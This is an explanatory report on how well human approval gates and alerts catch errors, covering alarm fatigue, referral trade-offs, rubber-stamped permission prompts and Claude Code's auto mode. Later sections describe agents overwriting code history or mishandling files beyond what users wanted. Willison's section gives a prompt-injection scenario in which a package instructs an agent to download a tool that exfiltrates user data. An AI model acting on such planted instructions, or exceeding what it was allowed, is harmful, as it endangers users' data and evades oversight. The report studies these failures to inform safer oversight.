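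Suppose the programmer's agent is wrong in 5% of its proposals and she wrongly refuses 1% of the correct ones. If its errors are as easy to spot as confused digits, 10,000 proposals would lead to 185 failures. If they are as hard to spot as misapplied rules, there would be 440. If the agent didn't need her approval, there would be 500. The same approval gate could prevent almost two thirds of failures or only about an eighth, depending on the kind of mistakes the agent makes.

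Competing tasks and lack of relevant knowledge also tend to raise m. Training can lower m for wrong instructions, but the students in Skitka's experiment still followed 43% of them after the most effective training. No remedy in that experiment reduced omission errors.

Estimating m is harder for a system that is almost always right, because these experiments contained far more errors than such a system would make. Those errors gave people many chances to become suspicious. A programmer whose agent makes one mistake in 100 proposals has far fewer chances, so she will probably miss a larger share of its mistakes than people did in the experiments, unless its mistakes are easier to recognise.

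## What do frequent warnings do to the people who must answer them?

An overseer who seldom sees an error may stop checking carefully. Warning her when something looks wrong could help, but if most warnings are false, she may start to ignore them all, including the true ones. This is called alarm fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where software interrupts doctors with warnings about the drugs they prescribe.

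### Why most warnings about rare events are false

Suppose one in 1,000 deletions at the programmer's company would destroy something valuable. A detector flags 90% of these dangerous deletions, but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 deletions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless, so the detector gives 90 true warnings and 4,995 false ones, or about 55 false warnings for each true one.

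In general, if p is the share of cases that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous cases flagged and f the share of harmless cases flagged, then:

share of warnings that are true = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When dangerous deletions are rare, flagging more of them barely increases the share of warnings that are true. Flagging every one would raise that share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. For half of the warnings to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

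A designer can usually reduce false alarms by raising the warning threshold, but the detector then misses more dangerous cases. The table shows three possible settings for the same 100,000 deletions.

| Threshold | Dangerous deletions flagged, of 100 | False warnings | False warnings per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 14,985 | 153 |
| Medium | 90 | 4,995 | 55 |
| High | 70 | 999 | 14 |

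The low threshold flags the largest number of dangerous deletions, but the number stopped also depends on how often staff act on the warnings. Suppose they act on half of the true warnings at the medium threshold and on 80% at the high threshold, because they see far fewer false ones there. They then stop 45 dangerous deletions at the medium threshold and 56 at the high one, so the less sensitive setting prevents more harm.

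Ignoring such warnings can be reasonable even when they are informative. At the medium threshold, a flagged deletion is nearly 18 times as likely to be dangerous as the average deletion. But if each check takes ten minutes, staff will spend about 9.4 hours on checks for every dangerous deletion they find. If losing a database means ten hours of extra work, checking every warning saves barely more time than it takes.

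### When is it right to override a warning?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts that software shows to doctors. Doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts, depending on the study. Common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. At an approval gate, a person checks the software instead of the other way around, but in both cases someone must decide whether an interruption deserves attention.

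Many of these overrides were sound. Researchers checked them against patients' records and clinical guidelines, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. For drug allergy alerts, the figure was at least 83% in every study that the review lists separately, but for drug interaction alerts it ranged from zero to 84%. Each study developed its own criteria, which may explain part of that range.

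Doctors can override most of the warnings that matter even when most of their overrides are appropriate. In one of the reviewed studies, Wong and colleagues found that doctors in intensive care overrode 93% of alerts about doses, and that 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, doctors rightly overrode about 83, wrongly overrode about ten and accepted seven. Even if all seven accepted alerts deserved a response, doctors overrode about ten of the 17 that did, or 60%. Five of the 23 studies checked for harm from drugs, and all five found more harm after inappropriate overrides.

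The false-alarm calculation helps explain why doctors override so many alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined an emergency department where software gave 39,286 alerts on 374,133 medication orders in under a year. Researchers reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28, or 7.3%, clinically relevant. They chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts may have been higher.

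Doctors respond differently to more specific warnings. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied alerts about certain painkillers for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process those drugs. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The number of alerts rose from 232 in 2020 to 612 in 2024, but the acceptance rate was 60% in both years. Nearly all the overrides involved patients who had taken such painkillers before. Based on the published counts, doctors accepted 96% of the alerts for other patients. This suggests they were using information about the patient, although having taken a drug before does not prove that it is safe.

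### What makes people respond less?

Alarm fatigue has at least two possible explanations. People may receive too much information to pick out what matters, or they may get used to a particular warning and stop noticing it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. From January 2010 to June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

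Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up about 26% of the reminders a typical clinician received and 32% of the drug alerts. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload does not seem to explain the decline.

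The 30% fall may reflect limited time during a visit. Suppose a clinician who gets three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, she would accept 14%, or 0.56 per visit. She acts on almost the same number, so the extra reminder mainly takes time from the others. This is a rough reading, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not experimentally vary the number of reminders.

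Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians got used to warnings. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, about flu vaccination, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are a small test, however, and in another study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

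Bad timing may also play a part. The reminders in New York usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal, so a prompt to update something else was not a priority at that moment.

People who accept fewer warnings may be rejecting only the useless ones, so lower acceptance does not by itself mean a higher miss rate. Ancker and colleagues did not review whether overrides were appropriate, but they cite a small study that did. The only factor it linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of unimportant alerts shown at the same time, which is more direct evidence that unnecessary warnings make people miss necessary ones. However, they also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of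 alerts and the share overridden, so volume alone is a poor predictor.

People may turn off warnings that become unbearable. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from patient-monitoring devices. The alerts' effects were mostly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some hospital staff ignored alarms or deliberately disabled them, and even an accurate alarm cannot alert staff to an emergency once it is disabled.

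### Does removing warnings help?

The strongest evidence comes from a Dutch trial described in *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*. Nine intensive care units switched, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave about 12% fewer high-risk combinations after the change, and more of the remaining ones were appropriately monitored. Patients also spent less time in intensive care.

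However, only five of the trial's nine units had drug-interaction alerts beforehand, so the other four gained warnings rather than losing them. The results support giving doctors a small number of relevant alerts, but they do not show how much of the benefit came from removing irrelevant ones.

Hospitals can also give some warnings more force than others. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of one hospital, reports how often each of three alert levels led to an intercepted prescription.

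| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.9%) |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 (1.0%) |

Reminders made up 42% of all alerts but only 1.3% of interceptions. Dropping them would have spared doctors more than 52,000 messages and lost few interceptions. These counts don't show whether doctors would then have been more attentive to the other alerts. The alert levels also covered different kinds of problem, so the hospital could not expect to intercept 97% of all problems just by making every alert mandatory.

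### When a system refers more doubtful cases

The designer of an AI agent faces a similar choice when deciding how often it should ask for help. If the agent refers more doubtful cases to a human reviewer, it makes fewer errors on its own, but the reviewer has more cases to check and may miss more of the errors in them.

In the formula for the net failure rate, the miss rate m then depends on the number of referrals, n. Let S(n) be the number of errors in cases the agent settles by itself, and D(n) the number in the doubtful cases it refers. Leaving out correct proposals that the overseer spoils, the total number of failures is:

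S(n) + m(n)·D(n)

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 proposals and refers the proposals it is least sure about to a human. The miss rates in this table are invented to show how the trade-off works.

| Referrals (n) | Errors the agent settles alone, S | Errors referred, D | Miss rate, m | Referred errors missed | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 10% | 5 | 55 |
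| 200 | 30 | 70 | 20% | 14 | 44 |
| 500 | 15 | 85 | 40% | 34 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 95 | 60% | 57 | 62 |

Total failures are lowest at 200 referrals, but a developer who counts only the agent's own errors would choose 1,000, because those errors fall from 100 to five. Going from 200 to 500 referrals puts 15 more errors in front of the programmer, and she catches nine of them. But she also checks everything less carefully, so she misses 14 errors she would have caught at 200 referrals. In this example, 1,000 referrals are still better than none.

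Errors also make up a smaller share of the referrals as the agent refers more. Half of the first 100 referrals are wrong, compared with fewer than one in ten of the 1,000. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so m, the share of errors the programmer misses, may rise even if the programmer has plenty of time.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model how each referral affects the next. In their model, a person improves briefly as she warms up, then gets worse with every case she handles, while cases that the AI handles do not tire her. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 cases, her accuracy after r referrals, once she has warmed up, is:

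0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + e^(0.1(r − 37.5)))

The reviewer is right about 96% of the time after 20 referrals but only 73% after 60. Zhang and colleagues trained a program to account for this decline when choosing which cases to refer. On four image datasets, it did better than methods that treat a person's accuracy as constant. Splitting the cases between the person and the AI also did better than leaving them all to either one.

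These tests used simulated people, so the results show what fatigue would imply for referrals, not how quickly real overseers tire. A company would have to measure m at several workloads to find its own best number of referrals.

### When agents produce more than people can read

The problem gets worse when several AI agents work together, because more agents produce more actions and messages to review. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls the resulting failure "oversight saturation". Reviewers begin to trust outputs without examining them and approve requests by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills to judge the agents' work. The report does not measure how often this happens. Its consultations with businesses suggest that few deliberately connect agents yet, although coding tools already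 start several agents to work on parts of a task.

A simple calculation shows when careful review becomes impossible. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses V for the number of outputs that need review, L for the time needed to review one properly and C for the reviewer time available. Proper review of everything requires:

V·L ≤ C

Suppose a programmer oversees ten agents that each make 20 requests a day, and a proper review takes three minutes. She would need ten hours to review them all, but she has six. She can either review 120 requests properly and leave 80 waiting, or review all 200 in less than two minutes each.

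More agents can also increase L. If the agents depend on one another's work, she may have to read several records to understand one request. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the relevant details are long, dense and spread across components that can change or disappear. If the time per request doubles to six minutes, the same 200 requests need 20 hours of review, which would take four people working up to six hours each.

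*Flow-by-Flow* reports that when patent examiners receive promotions that leave them less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion may change other things about an examiner's work, but the pattern suggests that hurried reviewers become more lenient. An overseer who becomes more lenient will have a higher miss rate, though she may also refuse fewer correct proposals.

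An organisation may not notice this change, because approvals continue at the usual pace. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that when decisions arrive much faster than people can verify them, people still give the required approval but base it on indirect signals instead of understanding. For the programmer, such a signal might be a passed automated test or a confident summary.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers by planting known errors in their normal work and comparing how many they catch with how many they catch when they have enough time. If the programmer catches 18 of 20 planted errors with ample time but only nine on an ordinary day, the workload has raised her miss rate from 10% to 55%. Her miss rate for real errors could be higher, because planting errors makes them more common than usual, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

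They also recommend limiting how many requests each reviewer handles. When requests exceed that limit, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause less important ones or add reviewers. It could also let automated rules decide low-risk, reversible actions, which would give reviewers more time for the remaining requests. But errors in those actions would then go through without a person seeing them, so this is worthwhile only if the rules are good at identifying low-risk actions.

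## When does approving each action become a formality?

Approval becomes a formality, often called rubber-stamping, when the reviewer would approve an action regardless of anything she is likely to notice about it. Refusing dangerous requests about as rarely as harmless ones is a better sign of this than a high approval rate. If 97 of an agent's 100 requests are harmless, even a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97 of them.

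When dangerous requests are rare, a reviewer like this can do more harm than good, because nearly everything she refuses is harmless. To find out whether approvals help, a company has to test reviewers on requests it knows are dangerous.

### One dangerous command among many

Claude Code used to require permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing this default with auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers.

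The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

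Fatigue explains only a small part of this result, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Each tester also saw only one such command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been faster and less careful from the start.

In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which is close to the 5% of dangerous commands that testers refused late in a session. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups and users refuse prompts for many reasons besides danger. But it suggests that, after 50 prompts, a tester's approval was very weak evidence that a command was safe.

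### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and it allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers alone let 910 dangerous commands through, and the classifier would have blocked 800 of them. The classifier alone let 116 through, and adding testers would have stopped only six of those, leaving 110 that both missed.

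Testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Commands that were hard for the classifier therefore seem to have been hard for people too, as with the endoscopists and their AI system. But Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and if the 116 misses were repeats of a few, the 5% depends heavily on those few.

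The experiment also removed an overseer's main advantage, knowing what she wants the agent to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history.

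The user in that case knew what she had meant. A paid tester on an invented project lacks that knowledge and has nothing of her own to lose, so a developer working on her own project might catch more than 5% of the classifier's misses if she reads the prompt. In the same article, Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

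The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month, of which 100 are dangerous. At the rates in the experiment, about 86 of the dangerous actions would get past people alone, 11 past the classifier alone and 10 past both.

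Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He imagines a software package with instructions to download files with a particular tool before running its tests. The tool is malicious and sends the user's data elsewhere. He is not sure that any version of auto mode could prevent this. A person would probably approve the download too, because the command looks like a normal step in running tests.

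### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model graded how harmful each session was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A harm grade of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database.

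Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least this severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has an advantage over the experiment because people were doing their own work and the harm was real.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Users chose their own mode, and those with the riskiest work may have kept manual approval, as Anthropic advises for important infrastructure. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. The model that graded the sessions may also have misjudged what users had asked for.

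The percentages also leave out how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the system flagged 200 with manual approval and 525 with auto mode. Then 6.3% of the 200 and 2.4% of the 525 would each be about 13 harmful sessions, and neither mode would be safer. Anthropic does not publish the flagging rates.

Anthropic ran both studies on its own product and has a commercial reason to favour auto mode, since it reports that business customers using the mode complete about 25% more code changes. The experiment does not depend on who chose which mode, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. The gap between them is so large that the classifier was very probably better than these testers at spotting obviously dangerous commands. It is much less certain how much the classifier reduces harm in ordinary work.

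### Why developers stop reading, or stop being asked

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent will do in terms of the user's goal. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not measure how often people catch dangerous plans.

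Many users have found ways to avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. According to Anthropic, many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. About 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

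People who switch off approval prompts may still be supervising the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience. But Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) note in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Some had apparently moved from approving each action to supervising the agent as it worked, which helps with mistakes they can see coming or reverse.

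Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These actions included opening sensitive files, connecting to outside services and running destructive commands. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were almost as likely to do this as the rest (61% compared with 67%), and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

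This matters because an action can do damage that never appears in the code. If an agent sends the contents of a password file to a stranger, a developer could read every line of the finished program and find nothing wrong.

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than others did. These findings rely on developers' own accounts of their habits, and the sample does not represent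 all developers.

Developers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and skipping review when they were in a hurry. The paper warns against reading repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may only mean that people are tired or need to get on with their work. A small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away, and only three read prompts carefully.

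Even an attentive developer may be unable to judge an action from its approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. Refusing every such request would halt normal work, so a developer who cannot see the script's contents has little choice but to approve it.

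One exception in the survey was that developers who inspected the exact changes in their agents' code were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands, without close review. This may be partly because they were used to having something specific to check, though they may simply be more careful people.

### When people do refuse

People can use approval prompts well when they understand the action and know what they asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them. The prompts described each action in plain language.

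The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They therefore decided wrongly about 19% of the time, whereas 39% of the actions would have been wrong without approval. They took about eight seconds per decision.

Their answers also depended on the action. About 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Only about 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who approved all 18 actions out of habit would not have made this distinction.

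More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were unrequested, and the session lasted only a few minutes. Claude Code users, by contrast, may answer hundreds of technical prompts, nearly all of them harmless. The experiment cannot separate the effects of plain language, short sessions and frequent errors, but it shows that approving each action is not always a formality. At the refusal rates Yan found, approval would reduce the number of wrong outcomes as long as more than about 9% of the actions were unrequested.

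People who saw fewer prompts were not more selective. Another group first set standing rules, such as always asking before spending money, and then saw an average of 10.9 prompts. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. The rules may not have caused the difference, because Yan added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, and each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. The result is still a reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone would restore careful review.

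### When a rule requires a person

A programmer can turn off prompts that she finds useless, but the law may require an official or an insurance doctor to sign each decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on this kind of oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

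The restriction on solely automated decisions is the easiest to get around. Taken literally, it stops applying as soon as a person has any role, so an agency can avoid it by having someone sign whatever the algorithm produces. To prevent this, some official guidance counts a decision as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But an official can meet that standard by overriding the algorithm when it is right. Green cites research on American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more people being jailed before trial.

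Green mainly argues that promises of human oversight make flawed algorithms seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether a defendant would reoffend, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the estimate. Green points out that such an estimate is useless unless it can change sentences, and if it can, it needs to be accurate and fair.

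Whether an ineffective reviewer does harm depends on what the agency would otherwise have done. Suppose officials working alone get 10% of cases wrong, an algorithm alone gets 15% wrong, and the algorithm with a reviewer gets 12% wrong. If the agency was going to use the algorithm anyway, the reviewer lowers the error rate from 15% to 12%. If lawmakers allowed the algorithm only because of the reviewer, the oversight rule has raised the error rate from 10% to 12%.

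Green gives good reasons to think that the second situation occurs, but cases like *Loomis* cannot show how common it is. Reviewers can also help, as in a study he cites of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green does not want algorithms to run unsupervised. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that people can oversee it, and get public approval before adopting it.

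### A signature every 1.2 seconds

The health insurer Cigna provides one of the best-documented cases of mass approval. A Cigna system compared patients' diagnoses with a list of treatments. If the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim without opening the patient's file. According to company documents that ProPublica obtained, doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

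At 1.2 seconds per claim, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending even three minutes on each would have taken 15,000 hours. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and expect the doctor to examine the patient's records. Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures could not have been a check on the system.

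Cigna replied that the system paid many claims quickly and gave doctors more time for complex ones, as OPB reported in an interview with one of the ProPublica journalists. It added that a denial should not cost patients extra if they had used an in-network provider. The speed of the reviews does not show how many denials were wrong, and a simple list may have been right about most of them. But if it was wrong, the doctor had almost no chance of noticing. The dispute continues in a California federal court, where patients asked on 30 October 2026 to bring their case on behalf of three million people, according to Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*.

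### Who takes the blame

Signing off on an action can also make a person appear to have controlled its outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how operators appeared to have had such control after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

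Newspapers and a presidential commission put much of the blame on the operators. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but she argues that others had left them in a position where they were likely to fail. The designers had not given them the information they needed, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The pumps had started automatically, and stopping them was a wrongful override under the failure formula, so this accident is poor evidence for giving operators more power over machines. It does support Elish's point about blame, because punishing the operators would have left the next crew with the same misleading display.

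Green describes a similar response to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a mistaken facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that the technology had not failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but the people who chose such an unreliable system had the power to stop using it, unlike the investigators.

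### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education and policing, but a programmer's clean-up agent would usually fall outside the category. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, overseers must be able to:

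- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely, such as by facial recognition, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A rule like this might have prevented the arrest in Detroit if both people had looked properly. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs missed as many events as people working alone, but those pairs worked together instead of checking separately as the Act requires.

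Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

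Article 14 goes further than the rules that require only some human involvement, because it covers overseers' understanding as well as their power to refuse. Cigna's doctors could refuse to sign, but a process that gave them 1.2 seconds and no patient file would be hard to call effective oversight. However, the article does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment would have easily understood the prompt, and all of them could refuse it, yet 86% approved the dangerous command.

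## What do trials and field data show about total failures?

People who make decisions with an AI system's help usually make fewer errors than they would alone, but often more than the system would make by itself. The evidence for this comes mainly from laboratory experiments that measured the person, the system and the combination on the same task. Data from cancer screening and road traffic cover real work with serious consequences, but they lack at least one of those three measurements, so they give only indirect evidence on whether an overseer makes a system safer.

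### A hundred experiments with people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of people using AI − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

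The full calculation also corrects for small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

| People using AI, compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
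| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The small average loss of −0.23 averages gains and losses. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two, but when the AI was better, letting people decide made the results worse than the AI's own.

Two tasks from one study show the difference. Both used the same participant pool and interface, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each.

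| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For the hotel reviews, the net failure rate was 31%, while the AI alone was wrong 27% of the time. Accepting all of the AI's errors would have led to failure in only 27% of cases, so participants must have replaced at least 5.5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. For the birds, the net failure rate was only 10%, so participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

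In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, as with a recommend-only system. Whether giving people the final say reduces errors therefore seems to depend largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task.

None of these experiments tested today's AI systems, which are far more capable than those of mid-2023. AI now probably outperforms people on more tasks, so human decisions may make results worse more often than they did then, except where people know something the AI does not.

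The kind of task mattered too. The human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and slightly better when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Overseers at an approval gate choose between fixed options, so the first result is more relevant to them. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answers, made no significant difference on average.

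These averages are a poor guide to any particular system. Nearly 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance, and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of it. Most of the experiments also measured average performance, which can hide differences in how severe the errors were.

### Do people need more chances to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the experiments underestimated people by giving them few chances to learn. In the typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only ten of the 74 studies that reported the experiments gave any participants this feedback.

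People using AI tended to do better than the stronger party alone in studies with feedback, and worse in studies without it. The estimated difference was 0.34 on the same scale, but the data are compatible with anything from −0.01 to 0.69. The estimated probability that feedback was associated with better results was 84%. The difference was larger, at 0.60, in studies where the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with a clear loss (g = −0.31), perhaps because people had no way to learn which explanations to trust.

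This is promising but weak evidence. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for several such differences one at a time and found the same pattern, but only 24 of the 370 results they analysed came from people who had both explanations and feedback.

The idea is still plausible because it fits the results of the experiments on persuasive AI advisers. An approval gate gives the overseer no feedback on the outcome unless someone checks it later.

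A single session also cannot show what happens after months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour might change with repeated use.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose doctors get 20% of diagnoses wrong without an AI system and 14% wrong when they first use one. After six months of use, they get 17% wrong, while doctors who have never used it still get 20% wrong. The immediate effect is a fall of six percentage points, and the habituation effect, from getting used to the system, is a rise of three. The overall effect, which they call global, is a fall of three points. If the doctors then lost access to the system and got 22% wrong, the skilling effect would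 be a rise of two points.

A one-session experiment would measure only the six-point improvement. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi recommend starting and stopping some people's access at random times, giving a second group access throughout, and giving a third group none.

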